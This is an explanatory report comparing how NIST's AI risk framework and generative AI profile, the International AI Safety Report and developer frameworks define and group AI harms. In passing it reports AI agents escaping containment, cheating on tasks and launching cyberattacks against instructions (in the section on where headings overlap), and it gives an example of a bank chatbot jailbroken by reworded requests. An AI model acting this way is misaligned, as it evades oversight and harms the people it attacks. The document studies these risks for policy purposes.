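# Which harms count in AI risk frameworks and harm taxonomies

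## What a harm taxonomy does, and the documents compared

A harm taxonomy sorts the kinds of damage that something can do into named categories. Governments, standards agencies, panels of scientists and AI companies have all written taxonomies for artificial intelligence, usually as part of a risk framework, a longer document that also sets out what an organisation should do about the harms listed. Discrimination, job losses, AI-written propaganda and the complete loss of human control over an AI system each have their own heading in some taxonomies but are missing from others.

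Harm here means damage to people, organisations, society or the environment. Risk also takes into account how likely the damage is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm". Two people can therefore agree that a harm would be terrible but disagree about the risk, because one of them thinks it will hardly ever happen. They can seldom settle the disagreement with numbers, and the report notes a lack of evidence even on how to measure the severity, prevalence and timing of the risks it covers.

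Naming a harm involves a choice, because the same event can fit several categories. Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to screen 1,000 job applications. Two hundred of the applicants are qualified, half of them women, and the tool rejects 60 of the 200. If 45 of those 60 are women, the tool has rejected 45% of the qualified women and 15% of the qualified men, and an auditor would classify the event as bias. An engineer might record an error rate of 30% and call the tool unreliable, since it does not do the job the employer bought it for. A labour economist would want to know how many other employers use the tool. If most of them do, the same 60 people may not get an interview anywhere in their trade, and the economist would classify the event as a labour effect.

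All three descriptions are correct, but they lead to different repairs. Adjusting the tool until it rejected 30 qualified women and 30 qualified men would close the gap between the sexes but leave the overall error rate unchanged. Cutting the wrongful rejections from 60 to 20 would lower the error rate, but those 20 might include 15 women and 5 men, so the rate for women would still be three times the rate for men, as it was before. Neither repair would change a whole trade's reliance on one vendor's software.

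### What people do with the lists

Developers test for the harms on their lists. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, concentrates on three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a new model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The framework requires stronger safeguards for a model at that level. Safeguards also cost money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

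The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion and defined a "Critical" level for it. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, saying that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes this explanation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and finds it unconvincing. OpenAI has other safety measures, but a model's skill at persuasion no longer triggers any action under this framework.

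Lists also shape the record of what has gone wrong. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor that attaches harm labels to each record. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) charts those labels through August 2026 but leaves out rare ones, showing only those that make up more than 0.5% of the total. A harm without a label cannot appear in such a chart, however often it happens.

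The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards and guidance, has also begun work on incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the findings of a meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US agencies were using by autumn 2026 for what they used to call artificial intelligence, regardless of how capable a system is. The incidents NIST considers include attacks on AI systems and harms that arise from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". It is debatable whether that wording covers a hiring tool that works as designed but still discriminates.

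A taxonomy affects research funding less directly. Bengio and colleagues end each section on a risk with a list of evidence gaps to guide future research. Funders who use those lists will find no gaps listed for a harm that has no section.

Regulators use lists more directly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, has given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI in credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and other business. Its table gives an illustrative risk for each component, and examiners who work from the table will tend to ask about those risks. A US policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would go further by having federal agencies publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months, modelled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards. Developers of riskier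 models would need stronger protections. As described, the levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so discrimination would not raise a model's level.

### The documents

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework, or AI RMF, on 26 January 2023, under a law Congress passed in 2020. It wrote the document over 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework is meant for organisations of any size, in any sector, that design, develop, deploy or use AI. OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) classes it as non-binding and voluntary. Version 1.0 is still current in December 2026, but a revision is under way. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and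 to climate change, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023).

NIST published a companion to that framework, the generative AI profile (AI 600-1), on 26 July 2024. A NIST profile applies the general framework to one setting or technology, in this case systems that produce text, images and other content. The generative AI profile names twelve risks and proposes actions against them. Like the framework, it is voluntary. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page also lists an April 2026 concept note for another profile, meant for operators of critical infrastructure.

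The International AI Safety Report is a review of evidence written for policymakers. It grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second and current edition, published in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members to its advisory panel, though the writing team had full discretion over the content. The report is not binding and makes no policy recommendations. It covers evidence up to December 2025, before OpenAI had designated any model as Critical.

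Developer frameworks are documents in which AI companies name the severe risks they test for and commit to a response. The first ones date from 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish one, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The companies write these documents themselves and can rewrite them, though a California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, now sets transparency requirements for them. Versions change quickly. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2, Google's at 3.0, Meta's at 1.1, and OpenAI's at version 2, from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) said in May that its framework was still the foundation of its approach. Constantin reported in August that the company was rewriting it, and in September OpenAI was still applying it to Astra.

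Independent experts drafted the EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice under the European Commission's AI Office. The code is for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and it covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the EU AI Act, which is law. More than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Several of the developer frameworks therefore come from companies that have also signed the code.

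### Five parts to compare

These documents serve different purposes, so just tallying which harms each one mentions would be misleading. It is more useful to examine the five parts each document has: a definition of harm, a test for including a harm, a way of grouping harms, the order and space given to each harm, and some consequence of being listed.

A framework's definition of harm limits what it can cover. NIST counts damage of any size to individuals, groups, organisations, communities, society, the environment and the planet. OpenAI's framework deals only with severe harm. The harm to the 60 rejected applicants clearly counts under NIST's definition but falls well short of OpenAI's threshold.

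An entry test is the condition a harm must meet before drafters will list it. For developers, that condition is mostly severity. NIST wrote its generative AI profile to help organisations find risks particular to generative AI. In the 2026 edition of their report, Bengio and colleagues cover only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so they left out bias, privacy, environmental impacts and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition had covered. A harm can be common and well documented and still fail tests like these. The hiring tool could appear in the 2026 edition as a reliability problem or a labour market issue, but no longer as a case of bias.

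How a taxonomy groups harms determines which ones are considered together, and so which specialists deal with them. The International AI Safety Report sorts harms by how they come about (malicious use, malfunction, or wide deployment across society), while developers mostly sort them by what a model can do. The same label can also mean different things in different documents. In the report, "systemic risk" means harm that results from widespread use of AI across society and the economy. In EU law, it means large-scale harm from the most capable models, so help with building a biological weapon can be a systemic risk under EU law and a malicious-use risk in the report.

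The order of harms in a document and the space each one gets are weaker evidence of priority. Drafters may put first the harm that worries them most or the one they can explain most easily, or they may list harms alphabetically, without ranking them. A harm may get twenty pages because there is a lot of research on it.

The documents differ most in what follows from listing a harm. Inclusion in the International AI Safety Report has no automatic consequence, while NIST's profile suggests actions for the harms it lists. Developer frameworks use if-then commitments, under which a company applies stated safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a stated capability. At the highest level, OpenAI also commits to halt further development until the safeguards are in place. For the most advanced models, the EU code adds practices such as evaluation, risk mitigation and serious-incident reporting.

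NIST can list twelve entries partly because no one has to act on them, whereas each addition to OpenAI's three could one day stop a product. This is probably one reason developers keep their lists short, so a harm's absence from a developer's framework is poor evidence that the company thinks it unimportant.

### Why the lists are contested

Some researchers and advocates want frameworks to give the most space to documented harms, such as discrimination. They argue that regulators can act on these now because the victims and the evidence already exist. Others put severe harms from more capable systems first, such as a pandemic engineered with AI help. They respond that a list based on past incidents will always leave out the first catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues describe the underlying problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not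 work, while those who wait for proof may leave society exposed.

Severe harms are not always well documented. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* describes the potential consequences of catastrophic risks as severe, and the evidence for them as coming mainly from capability tests and expert judgement, with little real-world exposure. It puts changes to employment, education and the way people think in a separate class, where present harm is limited and the effects build up over time. Slow harms like these are awkward for both groups because they are not yet well documented and are not sudden enough to look like a disaster.

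Both groups can also quote the same founding text, the declaration that governments issued at Bletchley in 2023. It stressed misuse, control and cybersecurity at the frontier of AI, but also recognised effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. When Bengio and colleagues narrowed their scope to the frontier, they said they meant to complement bodies that study the broader concerns, such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. This division of labour is reasonable as long as policymakers also read the other bodies' work.

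Many people work on both kinds of harm, so the split is easy to overstate. The senior advisers to the 2026 report include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned publicly about losing control of AI. They also include Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning. Company documents don't divide neatly either. NVIDIA's framework lists unlawful discrimination at scale alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and Cohere's covers illegal discrimination that arises in ordinary use, which would include discrimination by a hiring tool.

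## How the NIST framework and its generative AI profile select and group harms

NIST's AI RMF gives examples of harm and leaves each organisation to draw up its own list, while the generative AI profile provides a list and a criterion for what belongs on it.

### Victims and characteristics in AI RMF 1.0

A chart in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) groups potential harms by who or what suffers them. *Framing AI risks*, which adapts the chart, includes the following under harm to people: damage to a person's civil liberties, rights or safety; discrimination against a group; and harm to society. Harm to organisations includes disrupted operations, security breaches, lost money and a damaged reputation. *Navigating the NIST AI*, a guide from the compliance software company Hyperproof, lists the global financial system and supply chains under harm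 to ecosystems, alongside natural resources, the environment and the planet, so the category would include a forecasting error that emptied supermarkets across a country.

Because the hiring tool wrongly rejected applicants, individuals lost the chance of an interview, women as a group faced discrimination, and the employer missed good candidates and may face a lawsuit. The chart covers all these harms, but an engineer can't tell from it what to fix.

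For that, NIST uses seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- **Valid and reliable:** the system does its intended job and keeps doing it under the expected conditions. NIST treats this as the base for all the others.
- **Safe:** it does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment.
- **Secure and resilient:** it resists attacks and recovers from unexpected events.
- **Accountable and transparent:** people who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs.
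- **Explainable and interpretable:** people can find out how it reached an output and what the output means for them.
- **Privacy-enhanced:** it protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their information.
- **Fair, with harmful bias managed:** its designers have dealt with discrimination and other harmful bias.

These are properties of systems, and NIST links them to harm by arguing that neglecting them can make bad outcomes more likely and more severe. The hiring tool fails on both validity and fairness. Improving one characteristic can weaken another. For example, when data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which can affect fairness. NIST notes that analysis can reveal such a trade-off but cannot resolve it, because doing so depends on the values at stake.

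The characteristics are also a poor guide to harm from systems that work well. If a company replaces its call centre staff with an accurate, secure and fair AI system, the staff still lose their jobs, though the system has none of the seven defects. A review based only on the characteristics could easily miss the staff, but the chart of victims would prompt a reviewer to ask about them.

### Why the framework has no closed list

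NIST designed the AI RMF "to address new risks as they emerge", and considers this flexibility most important where a system's effects are hard to foresee. Developers often do not know how customers will use a system, and a list of harms that suited a hospital, a bank and a games studio would have to be very long or very vague.

The framework has a procedure with four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) instead of a list. An organisation first sets its policies and assigns responsibilities. It then maps the risks of a particular system by recording the system's intended purpose, likely users, and possible good and bad effects. This should give it enough information to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. If it goes ahead, it measures the risks it has found and manages them, starting with those it considers highest.

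In the NIST framework, severity affects how urgently an organisation should act, but not whether a harm belongs in the assessment. NIST gives top priority to risks of serious injury or death. Where severe harms are already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, it says development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage them. As written, this is about as strong as OpenAI's commitment to halt development at its highest capability level. But NIST sets no capability level that would trigger a halt, and it lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

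Two employers could both follow the framework yet map different harms for the same hiring tool. To guard against narrow assessments, NIST points out that the people a system harms are not always its users, and it recommends consulting communities that the system may affect. Still, an employer that never asks about rejected applicants may not discover how the tool harms them, and an outside auditor has no standard list to compare with the employer's.

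NIST had planned a formal review of the framework by 2028, before the White House ordered the current revision.

### The profile's entry test

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the government to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. The resulting profile, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), has the same main title as the framework, but here NIST names the risks itself. The profile includes only risks that are unique to generative AI or made worse by it, and that had "an existing empirical evidence base" when NIST wrote it. It excludes "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced systems.

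The first condition excludes little. Unvetted software from outside suppliers, for example, was a problem long before chatbots. NIST includes it because generative models need so much training data that people may be unable to check it all, and because they are so hard to train that many companies build on the same few models. Similar reasoning would admit almost any software risk that grows with scale. The condition does exclude harm from other kinds of AI. The hiring tool falls under the AI RMF alone if it ranks applicants with an ordinary statistical model, but the profile also applies if the employer has a chatbot read the applications.

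NIST applied the evidence condition unevenly. Its entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons begins with what generative AI "may" do "in the future". The studies it cites there found that language models gave people planning a biological attack minimal help beyond what a search engine offered, and NIST concedes that some of the capabilities it describes were beyond existing tools. So a harm seems to meet the condition if researchers have studied the risk. The condition cannot require that the harm has already happened, or even that current systems make it much more likely.

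That reading makes the exclusion of "speculative risks" harder to defend. By mid-2024, researchers were also testing models for deception and the ability to act on their own, and their results were no more speculative than those on biological weapons. NIST could reasonably distinguish the two, because a weapon is a familiar kind of harm with a known route to it, while nobody had shown how a model would escape human control. But that distinction is about how well people understand a harm, whereas the profile's stated condition is about evidence.

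Labour effects also fail the test for inclusion, so they have no entry. NIST mentions labour markets as something generative AI could affect, but notes in a footnote that few studies had looked at generative AI in particular. The test reflects the evidence available in July 2024, and NIST left open the possibility of adding risks in later versions as evidence accumulated.

### The twelve risks

The table below lists the twelve risks alphabetically, as the profile does. The last column shows how NIST groups them under the three headings of the International AI Safety Report.

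| Risk | What it covers | Heading in NIST's footnote |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to information or design help for CBRN weapons and other dangerous materials | Misuse |
| Confabulation | False content, confidently presented, that may mislead users | Malfunction |
| Dangerous, violent, or hateful content | Threats, incitement, advice on self-harm or crime, and hateful or stereotyping material | Malfunction |
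| Data privacy | Leaks, unauthorised use or de-anonymisation of personal data | All three |
| Environmental impacts | Damage to ecosystems from the computing needed to train and run models | Systemic |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Amplified social biases, worse performance for some groups or languages, and overly uniform outputs | Malfunction |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system, unjustified aversion to it, treating it as human, or emotional entanglement with it | Misuse |
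| Information integrity | Content that blurs fact, opinion and fiction, including large-scale misinformation and disinformation | Misuse |
| Information security | Easier cyberattacks, and new ways to attack AI systems themselves | Misuse |
| Intellectual property | Unauthorised copying of protected work, exposure of trade secrets, and plagiarism | Systemic |
| Obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content | Abusive imagery, including synthetic child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults made without consent | Misuse |
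| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from suppliers that nobody has properly vetted or can trace | Malfunction |

NIST explains that it labelled each risk by its outcome, its object or its source. Confabulation is something a system does, privacy is something a person loses, and the value chain is a place where problems enter. The categories therefore overlap a good deal. Suppose a hospital's AI system summarises a patient's records and invents a diagnosis of HIV. The invented diagnosis is a confabulation, and it is also a privacy matter because NIST recognises that a sensitive inference about someone can hurt them even if it is wrong. If a doctor then prescribes treatment without checking, this is also a human-AI configuration problem. An organisation that counted incidents by category could record this case as one, two or three incidents.

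NIST describes four dimensions along which the twelve risks vary, but it does not group them by any of these. The dimensions are the stage of a system's life at which a risk arises, its scope (a single model, one application or a whole ecosystem), its source, and how quickly it appears. NIST also links each risk to the AI RMF's seven characteristics, but the links overlap so much that they hardly distinguish the risks. At least nine of the twelve are linked to "safe", and human-AI configuration is linked to six of the seven characteristics. The links are useful as an index for a company that already organises its controls by characteristic.

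### The crosswalk in footnote 5

The closest NIST comes to grouping the twelve risks is in footnote 5, where it suggests "one possible way" to categorise them, based partly on the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report (published in May 2024 as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*). The categories are technical or model risks (malfunction), misuse by humans (malicious use), and ecosystem or societal risks (systemic). NIST lists five risks under malfunction, six under misuse and three under systemic risk. The total is fourteen because data privacy appears in all three categories.

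Data privacy could reasonably go under any of the three headings. A model that repeats a phone number it memorised in training has malfunctioned. Someone who uses a model to work out where a stranger lives is misusing it. And when many developers collect personal data from across the internet, everyone's privacy suffers, including that of people who have never used AI. Privacy is hard to place because the headings group harms by how they happen, while "data privacy" refers to what people lose. Splitting it into three entries would have solved this but made the list longer.

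Human-AI configuration fits much less well. NIST puts it under misuse, but the entry is mainly about people who trust a system too much, avoid it without good reason or become attached to it. The footnote equates misuse with malicious use, and a nurse who accepts a wrong dosage from a usually accurate system has no malicious purpose. An earlier passage in the profile gives some support for reading "misuse" as any use that goes wrong, since it mentions misuse by people "adversarial or not". But the same passage separates misuse from risks that "result from interactions between a human and an AI system", which is a fair description of what this entry covers.

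Other entries only partly fit their categories. NIST puts information integrity under misuse, though the entry includes false content that a model made up and people spread by accident. It puts homogenization under malfunction, but the profile's example of risks that reach beyond any single system is "algorithmic monocultures", in which many employers or lenders rely on the same model and so make the same mistakes. Rejected applicants could then be unable to get an interview anywhere in their trade, even if the model met its specification. Poor vetting of suppliers is also under malfunction, though the failure usually occurs in a purchasing department.

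The crosswalk gives every NIST risk a heading but leaves out topics in the interim report that have no NIST counterpart. It therefore omits loss of control, which the report treated as a possible malfunction, and the report's section on labour markets. A reader who saw only the footnote might conclude that the two documents cover the same topics. The crosswalk helps people who know one document find their way around the other, but it is unsuitable for comparing what they cover.

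### Who commented on the draft

NIST posted a draft of the profile on 29 April 2024. NIST (2024) asked for comments on it and three related drafts by 2 June. The draft profile alone had more than 400 suggested actions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*.

NIST's list of submissions on the profile has 82 entries. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI commented, while Google and Anthropic are not listed under their own names. Others came from defence contractors, bankers, health companies, universities, fair housing groups, the Tennessee attorney general's office with 13 states, and the advocacy group Queer in AI. Record companies and music publishers submitted jointly. At least nine submissions came from organisations concerned mainly with advanced AI, such as METR, Apollo Research and the Machine Intelligence Research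 Institute. Some commenters asked for a profile entry on misalignment, meaning a mismatch between what a system pursues and what people intend, but NIST did not add one.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, supported the focus on present risks but wanted a different structure. EPIC (2024) urged NIST to build on the general risks in the AI RMF and organise them around who AI harms and how. It reasoned that many precautions work for all kinds of AI, such as collecting less data, assessing impacts in advance and having testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

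In its full comment, EPIC (2024) recommended two typologies as a foundation. One, by the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove, classifies privacy harms by the kind of injury, such as economic, reputational or psychological. The other is a taxonomy of algorithmic harms by Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for research on bias in facial recognition.

The profile would class a fake intimate image as obscene, degrading or abusive content, which describes the image. Under EPIC's injury-based approach, an assessor would record the victim's distress, the damage to their reputation and perhaps the loss of a job. That record would be more informative for a court or a support service, but less helpful to the developer, who needs to know that the model can produce such images in order to stop it. EPIC's approach would also have kept attention on the same injuries as the technology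 changed, whereas several of NIST's labels are specific to what generative models did in 2024.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which represents nearly 400 companies, also wanted NIST to build on the AI RMF, but on a different part of it, the seven characteristics. SIIA (2024) argued that eleven of the draft's twelve risks already fitted under at least one characteristic, so a separate list seemed to imply a new approach to managing risk. Under SIIA's plan, confabulation would go under "valid and reliable", for example, and data privacy under "privacy-enhanced". NIST would then not have to update the list whenever research or the law changed, and other governments could match their guidance to the AI RMF more easily.

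SIIA singled out the environmental risk as not fitting the scheme and recommended that NIST deal with it elsewhere. This is the weakest part of the letter. The AI RMF's definition of a safe system explicitly mentions the environment, and NIST links environmental impacts to "safe" in the final profile. Moving the risk out of the scheme would have made it easier for companies to overlook.

SIIA's argument about scope was stronger. It pointed out that businesses had used generative AI long before the public had chatbots, and that many of the draft's actions made little sense for a company's internal tools. The draft also marked more than 315 actions as "foundational", or part of the minimum expected of organisations. SIIA wanted NIST to match the actions to the risk of each system, and to separate the duties of companies that develop models from those of companies that deploy them. For example,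 a small firm that licensed a chatbot could hardly document the sources of the chatbot's training data.

Nicholas Garcia of Public Knowledge, a US technology policy group, objected to how NIST handled intellectual property. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, Garcia (2024) argued that intellectual property harms are almost purely economic, whereas the other risks threaten safety, rights or society. Companies can budget for the damages set by copyright law, but nothing comparable exists for biased output or a polluted information environment. Companies may therefore put too much effort into copyright even without NIST's encouragement. They might also train on a narrower range of material to avoid lawsuits, which could make their models more biased.

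Garcia's evidence for overcaution comes from older disputes, such as those over abusive takedown requests and YouTube's automated copyright claims, not from AI developers' spending. The mechanism is still plausible, and it applies beyond copyright. When the law already gives companies a strong reason to avoid a harm, naming it in a voluntary list adds little and may divert attention from harms that companies have no strong legal reason to avoid.

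### What changed between April and July

Eight of the twelve names in the draft, which Hall and Atherton (2024), in *Generative AI Risk Management Resources*, used to build their own set of tools, survived unchanged. The other four are:

| April draft | July final |
|---|---|
| CBRN Information | CBRN Information or Capabilities |
| Dangerous or Violent Recommendations | Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content |
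| Environmental | Environmental Impacts |
| Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization | Harmful Bias or Homogenization |

The most significant change is that NIST removed "toxicity" from the bias category. In the final version, NIST puts hateful and stereotyping material under dangerous content, along with threats and incitement, and the bias entry focuses on amplified biases, unequal performance and uniform outputs. This separates offensive speech from unequal treatment, which need different tests. A developer can check for slurs one output at a time, but has to compare many outputs to find out whether a model treats women worse than men. The separation is incomplete, because NIST still discusses stereotyped images under bias.

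NIST also changed definitions while keeping the names of the risks. The draft's entry on information security referred to "ease of security attacks", according to Socket, a software security company. The final text specifies "automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities". The first half of the test for including a risk did not change. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* (2024) quotes the draft as covering risks "novel to or exacerbated by" generative AI, and the final text uses the same phrase.

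NIST appears to have acted on some of SIIA's comments. By SIIA's account, the draft used "generative AI" to refer generally to "dual-use foundation models", the executive order's term for certain large, widely applicable models. SIIA doubted that the term covered all foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers build many products on. In the final version, NIST refers to generative foundation models and treats dual-use ones as a subcategory. It also tells organisations that risks vary with a system's architecture, training mechanisms, training libraries and level of access, all of which SIIA had raised. The links to the seven characteristics also partly meet SIIA's main request, though NIST kept its separate list.

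Garcia had asked NIST to cut or revise a passage that could imply a right to payment for the use of journalism, and the final section on intellectual property has no such passage. It also lacks the warning against overemphasising copyright, which Garcia had wanted more than the cut or revision. NIST did not add data degradation, the new category EPIC had proposed out of concern that synthetic content would spoil the data used to train later models. The final profile discusses this problem as "model collapse" in the bias entry, but Garcia's letter suggests that the draft already did so, so EPIC's proposal was probably not the reason.

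After the comments, NIST changed some wording but kept the number of risks at twelve and didn't add or remove any subjects, perhaps because it had little time. It approved the final text on 25 July, less than eight weeks after comments closed. Footnote 5 also suggests haste. It still uses the old names "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations" and "Environmental", though it must have been written after the April draft because it cites an interim report that appeared in May.

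Comparing the draft and final lists of risks also doesn't show changes to the actions under each risk. Harmful bias remained among the twelve, but Tech Policy Press' *Without Accounting for Bias and Discrimination, AI Safety Standards Will Fall Short* criticises changes to the draft's specific actions on it, including those on involving affected people and testing for discrimination.

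## How the International AI Safety Report selects and groups harms

The International AI Safety Report groups harms by cause into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, the three headings that NIST borrowed for its footnote. All three editions use these headings, but the number of risks under them fell from thirteen in 2024 and 2025 to eight in 2026.

### What the headings settle

The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), introduced the headings. Malicious use is harm that someone deliberately uses AI to cause, such as fraud. Malfunctions can cause harm that the user did not intend, as when a hospital's system invents a diagnosis. Systemic risks come from wide adoption of the technology, so they can arise even if every user means well and every system works. They include the harm to the call centre staff who lose their jobs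 to an accurate AI system, which NIST's seven characteristics miss. *2025 AI Safety Report*, a set of slides by Knott, shortens the grouping to harmful intent, unintentional harm from use, and side-effects.

A reader sorts a harm by asking who or what caused it. People can often agree on the cause even when they disagree about how bad the harm is, and the cause suggests who might prevent it. Police can pursue a fraudster who uses AI, but keeping an AI system from inventing a diagnosis is a job for engineers.

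The report groups harms without regard to severity. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list two kinds of malfunction. The first is unreliability, which includes made-up facts and the kind of faulty code that programmers put up with every day. The second is a potentially catastrophic loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

The report also has no category for harms that come from developers' decisions. If a company releases a model too early because a rival is about to launch, any resulting harm is classified as malicious use or a malfunction. The interim edition treated competition between developers as a "cross-cutting risk factor", something that makes several risks more likely or more severe. The later editions discuss such pressures mainly in their chapters on risk management. An article in Tech Policy Press criticises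 a United Nations panel's report on AI on related grounds, for treating language models as independent operators rather than as products that somebody made.

### Where the headings overlap

Suppose a bank's chatbot must not change a customer's phone number without a security code. A fraudster who has no code keeps rewording the request until the chatbot makes the change, and then empties the account. This is malicious use because the fraudster meant to steal, but it is also a malfunction because a reliable chatbot would have refused. If forty banks license the same model, the same wording may work at all of them. The 2024 and 2025 editions of the report classed such "single points of failure" as systemic risks.

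The International AI Safety Report introduces malfunctions as something that can do harm "even when users have no intention to cause harm". This suggests that a harm involving both a malfunction and a malicious user belongs under malicious use. But an engineer who read only about malfunctions would then miss the failures that criminals exploit. The 2026 edition covers these failures much later, in its discussion of safeguards, where it notes that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

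Several harms also fit their categories awkwardly. The report listed privacy as a systemic risk in 2024 and 2025, yet the interim edition's summary illustrated it with users who extract personal information from a model through adversarial inputs, which sounds more like an attack. The interim edition also counted harm from misleading advertising as a malfunction, though a misleadingly advertised product may work exactly as its engineers intended. NIST put over-reliance on AI under misuse, while the 2026 edition puts it under systemic risks. Neither heading is quite right, since over-reliance does most of its harm when the system is wrong.

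Harms from AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human oversight, are the hardest to place. Every edition puts cyberattacks under malicious use. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, from September 2026, describes agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and had launched coordinated cyberattacks, against instructions. Such an attack has to count as a malfunction because no malicious user is involved. The victim needs much the same defences either way, but the report discusses them under malicious use.

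### The three editions side by side

The table below compares the risk sections of the interim edition with those of the first full edition (Bengio 2025, *International AI Safety Report*) and the second (Bengio and colleagues).

| Heading | Interim, May 2024 | First full edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
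| Malicious use | Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| Malicious use | Dual use science risks | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Product functionality issues | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges |
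| Malfunctions | Bias and underrepresentation | Bias | No section |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts |
| Systemic risks | Global AI divide | Global AI R&D divide | No section |
| Systemic risks | Market concentration and single points of failure | Market concentration and single points of failure | No section |
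| Systemic risks | Environment | Environment | No section |
| Systemic risks | Privacy | Privacy | No section |
| Systemic risks | Copyright infringement | Copyright infringement | No section |
| Systemic risks | No section | No section | Risks to human autonomy |

The 2026 report no longer has separate sections on six risks, five of them systemic. It adds a section on human autonomy, which covers weaker critical thinking, excessive trust in AI output, and loneliness among some users of companion apps. It keeps sections on the other seven risks but changes the names and scope of some. "Dual use science" could include any research with both peaceful and harmful applications, whereas its successors cover only biology and chemistry. "Manipulation of public opinion" became "influence and manipulation", which can also affect a single person.

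The 2026 edition still covers parts of the dropped subjects in other sections. Sexual images of people made without their consent, which violate privacy among other things, appear under criminal activity. The chapter on capabilities mentions that models do worse in languages that are less common in their training data, but treats this as a limitation of the technology, not as a harm to the people who speak those languages. A list of recent developments includes the fact that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, compared with probably under 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These mentions are a poor substitute for a section, which would also set out the evidence gaps and the challenges for policymakers.

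Fewer mentions of market concentration remain in the 2026 edition. The contents list has no section on it, although the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw says in a foreword that the report reviews wider impacts, including "concentration of power".

The team issued two shorter Key Updates between the two full editions because, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the field was moving too quickly for a single annual report. The first update, dated 15 October 2025 in the Australian government's *First key update* (2025), covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second, dated 25 November in the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), covered technical safeguards and risk management. Both were narrower than a full edition, so they did not replace the list of thirteen risks. The February 2026 edition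 replaced it, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* was still consulting that edition in October 2026.

### Why the list shrank

Every edition covers only harms that involve general-purpose AI. The interim edition excluded narrow AI, which does one task or a few similar ones, though it acknowledged that narrow AI could lead to biased hiring, car crashes and harmful medical advice. It focused on general-purpose AI because the drafters had little time, and because this kind of AI was advancing fastest and researchers had studied its risks less. A hiring tool that ranks applicants with an ordinary statistical model was therefore out of scope, even though the report had a section on bias. A model that does many tasks within one science qualifies, so the report can cover AI tools for biology. The interim edition also left autonomous weapons to other forums.

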